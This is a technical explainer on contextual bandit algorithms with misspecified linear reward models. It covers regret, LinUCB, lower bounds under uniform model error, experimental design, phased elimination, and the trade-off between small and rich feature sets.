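# Bandit Algorithms with Misspecified Reward Models: How the Definition of Model Error Changes Regret

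## Bandits, regret and reward models that are not exactly right

A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem with partial feedback. In each round, a learner sees some information about the situation (the context), picks one of several actions, and observes only that action's reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler in front of a row of slot machines can find out which one pays best only by playing them. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose articles and advertisements, and the algorithms also have applications in health care and farming.

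Many of these algorithms use a statistical model to predict the reward of each action. The usual guarantees assume that some setting of the model's parameters makes it exactly right, which is rarely true in practice. The theory of misspecified bandits is about how much reward a learner loses when the model is only approximately right, and the answer depends to a surprising degree on the definition of "approximately right".

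### The protocol

The standard example is a news website. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studies the front page of Yahoo. When a visitor arrives, the site knows some features of the visitor and of each article in its current pool, and it displays one article. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0, so the expected reward of an article is its click-through rate for that visitor. The site never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. An article that did badly in its first few displays may be a good one that was unlucky, and the site can only check by displaying it again and risking the loss of clicks. On a log of more than 33 million events, the paper's algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context.

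There are T rounds and K actions. In round t, the learner sees a context xₜ, chooses an action aₜ and observes a noisy reward rₜ with mean μ(xₜ, aₜ). The true reward function μ is fixed and unknown to the learner. Some results assume that the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, while others allow any sequence of contexts.

If the context never changes and the same actions are always available, the problem reduces to learning about one fixed list of K average rewards. This case is still interesting when K is very large and the actions have known features. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study it when each action has a vector of d numbers, the mean reward is nearly a linear function of that vector, and K may be far larger than d. Since a fixed action set is a special case of the contextual problem,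 anything impossible with a fixed action set is also impossible in the general contextual problem.

### Regret

Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing μ. For each round, take the mean reward of the best action in that context, subtract the mean reward of the action chosen, and add up the differences:

Reg(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ μ(xₜ, a) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ].

For algorithms that randomize, we take the expectation of this sum. It compares the learner with the truly best action, even if the learner's model could never identify that action. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* that a separate line of work compares the learner only with the best policy in some fixed class, which is an easier standard to meet when the class is poor.

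The most important property of regret is how it grows with T. Suppose one algorithm has regret √T and another has regret 0.05T. After 10,000 rounds, the first has lost 100 units of reward and the second 500. After 1,000,000 rounds, the losses are 1,000 and 50,000. The second algorithm has linear regret, so its average loss per round stays at 0.05 however long it runs. The first has sublinear regret, which means its average loss per round goes to zero. That average has already fallen from 0.01 to 0.001, and the algorithm ends up acting almost as well as someone who knew μ from the start.

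The order reverses over short horizons. For any T below 400, 0.05 T is smaller than √T, so a small permanent error can go unnoticed in a short experiment because exploration causes more regret.

### Function classes, least squares and realizability

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that treating every context as a separate bandit problem gives regret of order √(K·N·T), up to logarithms, where N is the number of distinct contexts. This is useless for a website, since hardly any two visitors have identical features. The learner has to carry over what it learned from one visitor to the next, which requires a function class F, a set of candidate reward functions f(x, a) such as all linear functions of d features.

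The usual way to choose among the candidates is least squares. Before round t, the learner picks the f in F that minimizes

Σₛ (f(xₛ, aₛ) − rₛ)²

over the earlier rounds s < t. If F contained only constants, the minimizer would be the plain average of the observed rewards. Least squares extends averaging to the case where no context ever occurs twice. The literature uses the term regression oracle for a subroutine that solves this problem, either round by round (online) or on a batch of data (offline), and many bandit algorithms consist of such an oracle plus a rule for exploring.

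Realizability is the assumption that μ itself belongs to F, meaning that some f in F satisfies f(x, a) = μ(x, a) for every context and action, including actions that the learner will hardly ever choose. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, describe the assumption as convenient and pervasive, but very strong. It is convenient because noise is then the only reason a fitted function differs from the truth, and more data removes noise. It also does not matter much which actions produced the data, because the same function is right for all of them.

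Under realizability, two regret rates serve as benchmarks. For linear models with d features, the optimal regret is about d√T, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of contexts or actions. With a fixed set of K actions, Lattimore and colleagues obtain √(dT log(KT)), which is better unless K is enormous. For K actions and an arbitrary finite class of |F| functions, the best possible rate is about √(KT log|F|). This bound grows slowly with the size of the class. Going from a thousand functions to a million doubles log|F|, which raises the bound by a factor of only 1.4. Both rates are sublinear in T, and a bound for a misspecified model typically adds a term for the model's error to one of them.

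### How LinUCB works

LinUCB is the best-known algorithm for linear models, and much of the work on misspecification studies LinUCB or ways to repair it. Li and colleagues named the algorithm, and UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Their simplest version keeps a separate set of coefficients for each article. Foster and Rakhlin's monograph uses a single unknown vector θ of d coefficients, and the mean reward of action a in context x is the inner product of θ with a known feature vector φ(x, a). Each round has three steps.

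1. **Fit.** The algorithm computes the least-squares estimate θₜ from all the data so far.
2. **Confidence ellipsoid.** It draws a region around θₜ that contains every coefficient vector still compatible with the data. The shape of the region comes from the matrix V, which is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the actions already taken. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that those actions have covered well and wide in directions that they have not.
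3. **Optimistic choice.** For each available action it computes the highest mean reward that any vector in the ellipsoid would give, and it takes the action for which this value is largest.

The value in the third step is the predicted reward plus a bonus, β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ), where β sets the size of the ellipsoid. With K unrelated actions and no context, the bonus for an action that the learner has taken n times is β/√(n+1). An action can therefore have the highest value either because its predicted reward is high or because the learner knows little about it. In the second case, taking the action teaches the learner more about it.

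The proof that this works uses realizability when it assumes that a true θ exists and lies inside the ellipsoid. Then the best action's optimistic value is at least its true reward, and the chosen action's optimistic value is at least as high as the best action's. The chosen action's true reward is below its optimistic value by at most twice its bonus. So the regret in any round is at most twice the bonus of the action taken.

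The last step is to add up the bonuses. The elliptic potential lemma, a fact from linear algebra, bounds the sum of φᵀV⁻¹φ over all T rounds by 2d log(1 + T/d). This holds because there are only d directions to learn about, and each action makes V larger in its own direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses then sum to at most β√(2dT log(1 + T/d)). For the ellipsoid to contain the true θ with high probability, β must be of order √d, up to logarithms, which gives the benchmark rate d√T, again up to logarithms.

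All of this depends on the first assumption. When the model is misspecified, there is no true θ for the ellipsoid to contain. The ellipsoid still shrinks, because its width depends on which actions the learner has taken, not on how well the model fits. The algorithm can therefore end up with a narrow confidence set around coefficients that give wrong predictions.

Optimism can lead to high regret even under realizability. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with N contexts and two actions, a good one whose reward is always 1/2 and a bad one whose reward is always 0. The class F contains the true function and N wrong ones. Each wrong function differs from the truth in a single context, where it assigns 1 to the bad action and 0 to the good one. When a context first appears, the data cannot yet have ruled out the function that is wrong there, so the optimistic learner tries the bad action. It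 does this once in every context, for a total regret of N/2, although log|F| is only about log N. To reach the rate √(KT log|F|) for every finite class, the learner needs a different exploration rule, such as the one in SquareCB, from Foster and Rakhlin's earlier work. SquareCB picks actions at random and gives less probability to those with lower predicted rewards.

### A crop model that is nearly right

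*Nonlinear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (Arya and Lin, 2025) treats the choice of a fertilizer rate as a bandit with a fixed action set. Each season the farmer applies one of six amounts of nitrogen, from 0 to 250 pounds per acre in steps of 50, and sees the resulting yield. The reward is profit, which is the value of the crop minus the cost of the nitrogen.

Arya and Lin illustrate misspecification with two of the standard curves agronomists use for how yield responds to nitrogen. In the Mitscherlich curve, yield rises ever more slowly toward a ceiling it never quite reaches. In the quadratic-plateau curve, yield follows a parabola up to a threshold and is flat beyond it. The two can look almost the same when plotted. In the example, the true response saturates smoothly, but the learner fits a quadratic plateau. The fitted curve can then be wrong where the response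 levels off, and so bias the estimate of the most profitable nitrogen rate.

For example, a Mitscherlich curve with a baseline of 80 bushels per acre and a possible gain of 120 gives a yield of 80 + 120(1 − e^(−0.015x)) at x pounds of nitrogen. The learner's curve in this example goes flat at 180 pounds. With two prices from Arya and Lin's simulations, $5 per bushel and $0.50 per pound of nitrogen, the three highest nitrogen rates give the following results.

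| Nitrogen (lb/acre) | True yield (bushels/acre) | True profit ($/acre) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 187.4 | 861.8 |
| 200 | 194.0 | 870.1 |
| 250 | 197.2 | 860.9 |

Whatever its parameters, the fitted curve predicts the same yield at 200 and 250 pounds, but the true yields differ by 3.2 bushels. The curve is therefore wrong by at least 1.6 bushels, or about $8, at one of the two rates, and more data cannot remove this error. The best rate beats its neighbours by only $8 to $9, so the error is nearly as large as the differences the learner must detect.

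Yet this error doesn't harm the choice between 200 and 250 pounds. The predicted yields are equal, so the farmer chooses the cheaper rate, which is in fact the better one. Errors of the same size but in opposite directions at 150 and 200 pounds would reverse the order of those two rates and could leave the farmer with the wrong rate season after season.

Arya and Lin simulated this kind of mismatch over 100 rounds, with ten runs per algorithm. The algorithms that fitted the quadratic plateau had more regret than in a matching experiment where the model was correct, but much less than LinUCB with a straight-line model of yield or a method that averages over the nearest rates already tried. This is encouraging for a farmer who has few seasons to learn from. But it is weak evidence about how regret grows in the long run, because 100 rounds is easily few enough for regret from exploration to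 mask a small linear term.

### What "off by epsilon" can mean

Misspecification "can be formalized in many ways", as Foster, Gentile and colleagues put it, and even the crop example allows several. One could report the largest error at any nitrogen rate, which in a contextual problem becomes the largest error over all contexts and actions. This uniform error is still a common choice. Both *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) and *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) use it to extend their regret bounds to models that are not exact. One could instead average the error over the contexts that actually occur, take the mean squared error under some distribution of actions, or add up the errors over the rounds. Another option is to compare the error at each action with how much worse that action is than the best one, so that an error hardly counts if the action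 is far worse than the best.

The same model can have a large error by one of these measures and a tiny one by another, and the corresponding regret bounds differ in form as well as size. We therefore need to know which of these errors must be small for a learner to do well, and whether regret can grow more slowly than T even when one of them is greater than zero.

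## Uniform error: why a small error everywhere can force linear regret

The uniform error is the largest gap between the true reward function μ and the best function in the class F, over all contexts and actions:

ε = min over f in F of [ max over (x, a) of |f(x, a) − μ(x, a)| ].

A small ε is a strong assumption, because it limits the model's error even at actions that the learner never takes. Still, a learner using a linear model with many features can lose much more than ε per round, and with enough actions no algorithm can avoid this.

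Part of the loss has a simple explanation. Suppose the learner somehow knew the best function f in F and always took the action â with the highest prediction. At the truly best action a\*, f is at most ε too low, and at â it is at most ε too high. Therefore

μ(x, a\*) − μ(x, â) ≤ [f(x, a\*) + ε] − [f(x, â) − ε] ≤ 2ε,

where the last step holds because f predicts at least as much for â as for a\*. Knowing f would thus limit regret to 2εT. This is still linear regret, but a loss of 2ε per round may be acceptable if the model is good, and the actual loss is often smaller. The crop model's error of at least $8 an acre would permit a loss of $16, yet that model ranked the two highest nitrogen rates correctly.

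But the learner does not know f and has to find it, or at least a good action, from the rewards of the actions it has tried. Most of the regret comes from this search.

### A reward hidden at one action

In one example, the class F contains only constant functions, and one of K fixed actions has a reward of 2ε while the others have a reward of 0. The constant function ε is wrong by ε at every action, so the uniform error is ε. A constant function has the same value at every action, so the learner can only try actions one after another, losing 2ε in each round until it finds the best one. If K is at least T, the search takes about half the rounds or more on average, and regret is at least about εT. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites a lower bound of the same order, which Bogunovic and Krause proved for bandits with Gaussian process models.

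Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that features can be useless for this search, and that with many features an error of ε can hide a reward far larger than 2ε. Their proof is about reinforcement learning, where a learner makes several decisions in a row. The learner walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each level, and only one of the exponentially many endpoints has a reward. The learner knows the whole tree but not which endpoint has the reward. Lattimore and colleagues turned this into a bandit problem in which each action corresponds to an endpoint.

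The construction starts with the features. In d dimensions, at most d unit vectors can be exactly orthogonal, which means that the inner product of any two of them is zero. If the inner products only have to be small, there is room for exponentially many vectors. For any γ between 0 and 1, there are K unit vectors whose inner products with one another all lie between −γ and γ, as long as

d ≥ 8 log(K)/γ².

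This fact follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about fitting many points into few dimensions. Du and colleagues also prove it directly by drawing the vectors at random. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have an inner product of size about 1/√d. Under the condition on d, the inner product exceeds γ in absolute value with probability at most 1/K². There are fewer than K²/2 pairs, so with probability above one half, all the inner products are at most γ in absolute value.

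Each of the K actions gets one of these vectors as its features φ(a). One action, a\*, has reward δ, and all others have reward 0. The linear function with coefficients θ = δφ(a\*) predicts the reward of action a as δ times the inner product of φ(a\*) and φ(a). At a\* the prediction is exactly δ, because φ(a\*) has length 1. At every other action it lies between −δγ and δγ, while the true reward is 0. With γ = ε/δ, the error is therefore at most ε everywhere.

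The same features work for every choice of a\*, so the learner can't identify a\* from the features, the value of ε and the fact that only one action has a nonzero reward. Trying a wrong action yields a reward of 0, which rules out only that action. The learner therefore has to try about half of the K actions on average, even if the rewards are noiseless. Randomizing the order doesn't help, because if a\* is chosen at random, every search order takes equally long on average.

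This is surprising because a good linear function exists, and a learner who knew θ would take a\* in the first round and have no regret. But there are K such functions, one for each possible location of the reward, and the learner can only tell them apart by searching.

### How many tries the search takes

Call an action δ-optimal if its reward is less than δ below the best. In the construction, only a\* qualifies. Taking K as large as the condition on d permits, Lattimore and colleagues show that for every δ > ε there are features for which any learner that is sure to find a δ-optimal action needs, in the worst case, an average of at least

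(1/2) exp( ((d − 1)/8) · (ε/δ)² )

tries. For d = 1001 and δ = 2ε, the exponent is 125 × 1/4 = 31.25, and the bound is about 1.9 × 10¹³. At a million tries per second, the search would take about seven months.

The bound falls quickly as the learner becomes less demanding:

| Required accuracy δ | Minimum number of tries, d = 1001 |
|---|---|
| 2ε | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 3ε | 540,000 |
| 5ε | 74 |
| 10ε | 2 |

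When δ is ε√d, about 32ε here, the exponent is only 1/8 and the bound is trivial. An algorithm by Lattimore and colleagues reaches an accuracy of order ε√d after a number of tries that grows only slightly faster than d. The learner can therefore choose between an error of order ε√d after a short search and an error close to ε after a search exponential in d.

This result concerns the worst features, and some features are harmless. Lattimore and colleagues give the "silly example" of features that are all zero. Every linear function then predicts 0, so every true reward must lie within ε of 0 and every action is within 2ε of the best. But random vectors can serve as hard features, so Du and colleagues conclude that almost all features are hard when the reward is at a single unknown place.

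### The bound on regret

For regret, K and T are given, and the hidden reward should be as large as possible. The condition on d allows δ to be about ε√((d − 1)/(8 log K)). The learner loses δ in every round before it finds a\*, so its regret is at least of order

ε · √((d − 1)/log K) · min(T, K).

Lattimore and colleagues prove this bound, and Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) prove it again in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* for learners that take many actions at once. When K is at least T, the bound is of order ε√d·T, up to logarithms. It is linear in T, and no algorithm can do better on all such problems. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) also states a lower bound of order ε√d·T for misspecified linear bandits. Upper bounds have a term of the same order, including the recent one in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*.

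At realistic sizes, the logarithm and the constant make the hidden reward much smaller than √d·ε. With d = 1001, a million actions, a million rounds and ε = 0.05, the square root of 1000/(8 × 13.8) is about 3, so the hidden reward is about 3ε, or 0.15, while √d·ε is about 1.6. The search takes half a million rounds on average, so the regret is about 75,000. With a million actions, the construction needs more than 440 features before the hidden reward exceeds the 2ε from the example with constant functions. This proof therefore gives no reason to expect a loss per round much above 2ε for a model with 20 features.

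### Few actions, and algorithms that trust the model

The factor min(T, K) limits the lower bound. If K is much smaller than T, the learner has enough rounds to try every action. It can ignore the features and run UCB, the standard algorithm for unrelated actions, which keeps a separate average and confidence bonus for each action. UCB's regret is about √(KT), however large the linear model's error is.

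Suppose K = 1000, d = 20 and ε = 0.05. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(KT) and ε√d·T are both about 4,500 at T = 20,000. After a million rounds, √(KT) is about 32,000 and ε√d·T is about 224,000. For a fixed number of actions, a uniform error above zero therefore does not force linear regret in the long run, but the learner has to give up the benefit of the features. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for problems where every other action is worse than the best by at least some gap Δ. Once T exceeds K, its lower bound is of order (K/Δ) log T, up to further logarithmic factors. An ordinary bandit algorithm achieves this, so the features give no advantage on these hard problems.

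A learning algorithm on a news website can't ignore the features, because nearly every visitor is a new context. If it did, the number of separate rewards to estimate would grow with T, and it would never finish exploring.

An algorithm that relies on linearity can have linear regret even with only two actions. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) show this in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* for OFUL, an optimistic algorithm that works in the same way as the version of LinUCB with a single coefficient vector. Suppose that the actions have one feature each, with values 1 and 2, and rewards of −1 and −0.5. A linear model must predict twice as much reward for the second action as for the first. Both rewards are negative, so the fitted coefficient is negative and the model predicts that the second action is worse. Once its confidence set is narrow, OFUL takes the first action forever and incurs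 regret of 0.5 per round. UCB would learn within a few rounds that the second action is better.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep the rate d√T on every linear problem and also avoid linear regret on every misspecified one. Suppose an algorithm has regret of about d√T on every linear problem, and it runs on a linear problem with about √T actions. For fixed d, it can take bad actions only about √T times in total. Since there are about √T bad actions, it must take at least one of them only a handful of times. If the reward of that action alone is changed so that it becomes the best, the algorithm still hardly ever tries it, so it behaves almost as before and has linear regret.

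This argument needs only √T actions, while the search for a hidden reward needs T. But it applies only to algorithms that are nearly optimal on linear problems, and the change to the single reward may be large. UCB, which isn't nearly optimal on linear problems, would have a regret of about T^(3/4) with √T actions. Linear algorithms achieve low regret under realizability by not checking most actions, which is also why they miss the one whose reward was changed.

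Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose to test for linearity first. Their algorithm, Robust Linear Bandit (RLB), works as follows.

1. It takes d + 1 of the actions k times each.
2. It fits a linear model to the first d of them and computes an interval for the reward that the model predicts for the last one.
3. It computes a second interval for the last action from that action's own observed rewards.
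4. If the two intervals overlap, it treats the problem as linear and runs OFUL from then on. If they don't, it runs UCB.

The test can only detect widespread errors. Ghosh and colleagues require a "non-sparse" deviation, meaning that for d + 1 randomly chosen actions, the linear prediction for the last one must be wrong by at least some fixed amount, with probability at least 1 − β. RLB then has regret of order d√T if the model is exactly linear and of order √(KT) if the deviation is non-sparse. The second guarantee assumes that β is negligible, since the full bound also contains a term proportional to βT. The test almost always misses a single exceptional action. With 1000 actions and 20 features, a sample of 21 actions has a 2.1% chance of including it.

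In simulations with these numbers and k = 50, Ghosh and colleagues found that RLB closely matched OFUL on linear problems and UCB on non-linear ones, apart from the regret from the first 1,050 rounds. However, the non-linear problems were easy to recognize because the deviation was larger than 2 at every action, while the mean rewards in the simulation were between 0 and 1.

Their test on real data is more informative. They formed 500 clusters with 50 features from a Yahoo data set of user ratings between 0 and 4, and treated each cluster as an action whose reward was its average rating. A linear regression had an average error of 0.15 and a maximum error of 0.67, compared with a mean reward of 1.13. OFUL had high regret, and UCB did better. With k = 70, RLB correctly switched to UCB after 3,570 rounds of sampling. With k = 10, the intervals were too wide to show any conflict, so RLB chose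 OFUL and also had high regret. The gap between the average and maximum errors also shows that the maximum over all actions can be a very pessimistic description of a model.

### Why supervised learning does not pay the factor √d

In supervised learning, the same kind of model error does much less harm. Suppose that a learner sees n examples from some distribution P and must predict the rewards of new examples from P. Under standard conditions, as Lattimore and colleagues note, least squares has a mean squared error of order

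d/n + ε².

More data shrinks the first term toward zero, leaving ε² with no factor of d. For comparison, squaring a bandit learner's per-round loss of ε√d gives dε².

The hidden reward shows where the difference comes from. If P is uniform over a million actions, one of which has a reward of 0.15 and the rest zero, a model that predicts 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This is excellent by the standards of supervised learning, but the model is useless for choosing an action because it is wrong about the only action with a reward.

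An average over P gives little weight to large errors at rare actions. A bandit learner has to find the maximum, so a large error at a single action can determine its choices in every later round. The learner also chooses its own data. Du and colleagues describe the difficulty as a mismatch of distributions, because the learner doesn't know under which distribution of actions it should make the error small. A distribution with enough weight on a\* would solve the problem, but choosing it requires knowing a\*. The choice of distribution comes up again when misspecification is defined as a mean squared error.

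Chan and colleagues conclude that a small set of features reduces the regret from exploration, but its error adds some regret in every round, and over a long horizon this added regret can outweigh the reduction. A learner that expects to take a very large number of actions may therefore do better with a richer set of features, even though exploration then takes longer.

### When a small error shows that the features are informative

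At first, the lower bound seemed to conflict with older results based on the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced. The eluder dimension of a function class is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action is still uncertain given the earlier ones, meaning that two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier actions but differ on the new one. For linear functions it is about d, up to logarithmic factors, which suggests that a learner should need only about d tries.

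Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain how both results can be true. Using the older theory, they prove that a learner can find an action within ε′ of the best after at most 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) tries, provided that

ε′ ≥ 2ε(1 + √(3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)))).

The learner keeps every coefficient vector that fits the first t observations with a total squared error of at most ε²t. This set always contains the best vector, since its error is at most ε on each observation. The learner then tries the action for which the predictions in the set differ the most. If they differ by at least 2ε√t, the observation adds substantial information about some direction in the d-dimensional space, and by an argument like the elliptic potential lemma this can't continue for more than about d rounds. After that, the predictions for every action agree to within 2ε√t.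 Since t is about d by then, the remaining uncertainty is of order ε√d, the same quantity as in the lower bound.

The two results therefore cover different cases. For a hidden reward of 1, the construction needs ε√d ≥ √(8 log K). For an accuracy of ε′ = 1/4, the learner's guarantee holds whenever ε√d ≤ 1/100. With 10,000 features and a million actions, the construction needs an error of at least 0.105, while the guarantee holds for errors of at most 0.0001. Neither result covers errors between these values, although Van Roy and Dong point out that their 1/100 is stricter than necessary.

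Van Roy and Dong interpret the two cases in terms of information. In the hard case, one can generate the features at random without knowing anything about the rewards. With a million actions, 10,000 random features achieve an error of 0.105 for any reward function that is nonzero at only one action, so an error of that size is no evidence that the features are related to the rewards. Random features could not produce an error much smaller than 1/√d, so features that achieve one must contain information that helps the learner. One therefore can't judge a given value of ε without knowing d, since an error of 0.05 is a good sign with five features but may mean nothing with 50,000.

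An assumption about the coefficients can also rule out the hidden reward. Lattimore and colleagues were only "modestly optimistic" that sparsity, where most coefficients are zero, would help. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, show that it does when very few coefficients are non-zero. If only s of the d coefficients are non-zero, a learner can get within order ε of the best action in about (1/ε)^s · C(d, s) tries, where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. Their algorithm lists every choice of s features together with a fine grid of coefficients. Whenever two candidates predict clearly different rewards for an action, it tries that action and discards a candidate whose prediction doesn't match the reward. The hidden reward doesn't defeat this algorithm, because the vector δφ(a\*) from the random construction has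 no zero coefficients. For d = 1001, s = 2 and ε = 0.05, the number of tries is about 200 million, up to a constant factor. Dong and Yang also prove that any learner whose error grows more slowly than s·ε needs a number of tries exponential in s.

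## Uniform error: algorithms that reach the lower bound

Several algorithms match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, losing about ε√d per round to model error. They still fit the model by least squares, but either choose carefully which actions to measure or widen their confidence bonuses to allow for this error.

### Which actions to measure

A learner uses a linear model to extrapolate from the actions it has tried to the others, and this can magnify a small model error. Suppose there is a single feature, with value 0.1 for one action and 1 for another, and the best linear model is wrong by ε at each. A learner that measures only the first action estimates the coefficient by dividing the reward by 0.1, so the estimate can be off by 10ε, and the prediction for the second action by about as much. If the learner measures the second action instead, the estimate is off by at most ε.

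The theory of optimal experimental design extends this idea to d features. A design ρ is a probability distribution over actions that gives each action's share of the measurements. Its quality depends on the matrix G = Σₐ ρ(a) φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ through the number

g(ρ) = max over b of φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b),

which is proportional to the largest variance of the least-squares prediction at any action. The average of φ(a)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a) under ρ is always exactly d, so the maximum can't be less than d. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, some design reaches d, and the same design maximizes the determinant of G. Lattimore and colleagues use a design that is nearly as good, with g(ρ) ≤ 2d, because it needs very few actions: at most 4d log log d + 16, however large K is.

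Least squares on such a design multiplies the model's error by at most about √(2d), and the proof takes only a few lines. Write the true reward as μ(a) = θᵀφ(a) + Δ(a), where θ is the best coefficient vector and |Δ(a)| ≤ ε, and suppose there is no noise. The learner measures each action in the design once and computes

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σₐ ρ(a) μ(a) φ(a).

The linear part of μ contributes exactly θ to this sum, so θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σₐ ρ(a) Δ(a) φ(a). At any action b, the prediction therefore differs from θᵀφ(b) by at most

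ε Σₐ ρ(a) |φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a)| ≤ ε √( Σₐ ρ(a) (φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a))² ) = ε √( φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b) ) ≤ ε√(2d).

The first inequality holds because an average is never larger than the root mean square. The equality holds because the sum of ρ(a)φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ is G. The model is also wrong by up to ε at b, so the prediction there is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward, and the action with the highest prediction has a true reward within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best.

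For d = 1001, this is about 92ε, and the design contains at most about 7,800 actions. A learner that accepts an error of 92ε therefore needs about 7,800 tries, however many actions there are in total. This guarantee is consistent with the lower bound, because the learner will probably miss the hidden reward, but the reward it loses is only about 3ε.

The design reduces the number of tries but not the computation. Finding it requires going through the features of every action, which takes roughly Kd² steps, or about 10¹² for a million actions.

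The factor √(2d) is for the worst-case features, and many feature sets have a smaller factor. For a given set of measured actions, let λ be the largest possible ratio of a linear function's maximum absolute value over all actions to its maximum absolute value over the measured ones. Lattimore and colleagues show that with the best choice of q actions to measure, a learner can predict every reward to within about ε(1 + 2λ), and that no learner with q tries can guarantee better than ε(1 + λ). If every action's features are a weighted average of the measured actions' features, then λ = 1 and the predictions are within about 3ε, regardless of d.

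### Phased elimination

When rewards are noisy, the learner has to measure each action in the design many times and should stop measuring actions that are clearly bad. The phased elimination algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues does this in phases of doubling length. It starts with all K actions and m = 4d log log d + 16, and each phase has five steps.

1. It computes a near-optimal design for the actions that remain.
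2. It takes each action a in the design mρ(a) times, rounded up.
3. It fits a linear model to the rewards from this phase alone.
4. It eliminates every action whose predicted reward is more than 2√((4d/m) log(KT)) below the highest prediction.
5. It doubles m.

The threshold in the fourth step is twice the largest error that noise is likely to cause in a prediction, and it shrinks by a factor of √2 from one phase to the next. Early phases eliminate little. With d = 20, K = 1000, a million rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold stays above 1 for the first six phases, or about 7,000 rounds. The algorithm then begins to remove the worst actions, and the design concentrates on the rest.

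Lattimore and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

√(dT log(KT)) + ε√d · T log T.

The first part is the regret under realizability, and the second matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when K is comparable to T. None of the algorithm's five steps uses ε, so it can run when ε is unknown.

The final log T appears because the algorithm is not given ε. In every phase, the model's error can shift each prediction by up to 2ε√d, and the threshold does not account for this, so the algorithm may eliminate the best remaining action. It always keeps the action with the highest prediction, whose reward is then lower by at most 2ε(1 + 2√d). This loss can recur in each of the roughly log T phases, for a total of order ε√d · log T per round. If ε is known, adding 4ε√d to the threshold keeps the best action through every phase with high probability and removes the extra logarithm.

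### Why LinUCB fails when the actions change

Elimination works only if the same actions recur, which they don't on a news website. Such problems are usually handled with an optimistic algorithm like LinUCB, but Lattimore and colleagues show by example that LinUCB can incur a large loss even when the uniform error is small.

The example has two features and no noise, and the best linear function has coefficients (1/2, −1/2). In the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one action available at a time, and its features alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). In the second half, the learner can choose between actions with features (2, 1) and (0, 0). For ε = 0.1, the rewards are as follows.

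| Rounds | Features | Best linear function | True reward | Fitted prediction after the first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, odd | (0.1, 0) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| First half, even | (0, 0.1) | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second half | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second half | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best linear function is never wrong by more than 0.1. But the features in the first half are so small that an error of 0.1 reverses the sign of both coefficients. Least squares fits the coefficients (−1/2, 1/2), which match all the data but give the wrong prediction for (2, 1).

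With a million rounds, LinUCB's bonus for (2, 1) has shrunk to about 0.37 by the time this action appears. Its optimistic value is then about −0.13, so LinUCB takes (0, 0), whose value is 0. Because the features of (0, 0) are all zero, the learner gets no information from taking it, and LinUCB repeats the mistake in all of the remaining 500,000 rounds, for a regret of 250,000. This happens for any ε above zero once T is large enough compared with 1/ε², so the regret is about T/4 even when ε is tiny. An experimental design would have avoided the problem by measuring an action with large features, but here the contexts determine which actions the learner can measure.

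The repair is to add a second bonus for each action a,

ε Σₛ |φ(a)ᵀV⁻¹φₛ|,

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds and φₛ is the feature vector of the action taken in round s. This is the most that errors of size ε in the past rewards could have shifted the prediction for a. In the example it is about 3 for the action (2, 1), so LinUCB takes that action as soon as it appears. Since the optimistic value can no longer fall below the best linear function's prediction of 0.5, LinUCB also takes it in every later round.

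The regret analysis is the usual one for LinUCB with one more sum to bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the elliptic potential lemma, the new bonuses add up to at most order ε√(d log T) · T, and the total regret is of order

d√T log T + ε√(d log T) · T.

This is again close to the lower bound, but the algorithm needs to know ε to compute the bonus. Lattimore and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle changing action sets without knowing ε, although later algorithms can.

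### A small or a rich set of features

Up to logarithms and constants, the regret bound for the repaired LinUCB is d√T + ε√d · T, where the first term comes from exploration and the second from model error. Adding features can reduce the error but requires more exploration. For example, the bound is about 10√T + 0.16T for a small model with 10 features and an error of 0.05, and 100√T + 0.01T for a rich model with 100 features and an error of 0.001.

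| Rounds | Model | Exploration, d√T | Model error, ε√d · T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | d = 10, ε = 0.05 | 1,000 | 1,581 | 2,581 |
| 10,000 | d = 100, ε = 0.001 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | d = 10, ε = 0.05 | 10,000 | 158,114 | 168,114 |
| 1,000,000 | d = 100, ε = 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |

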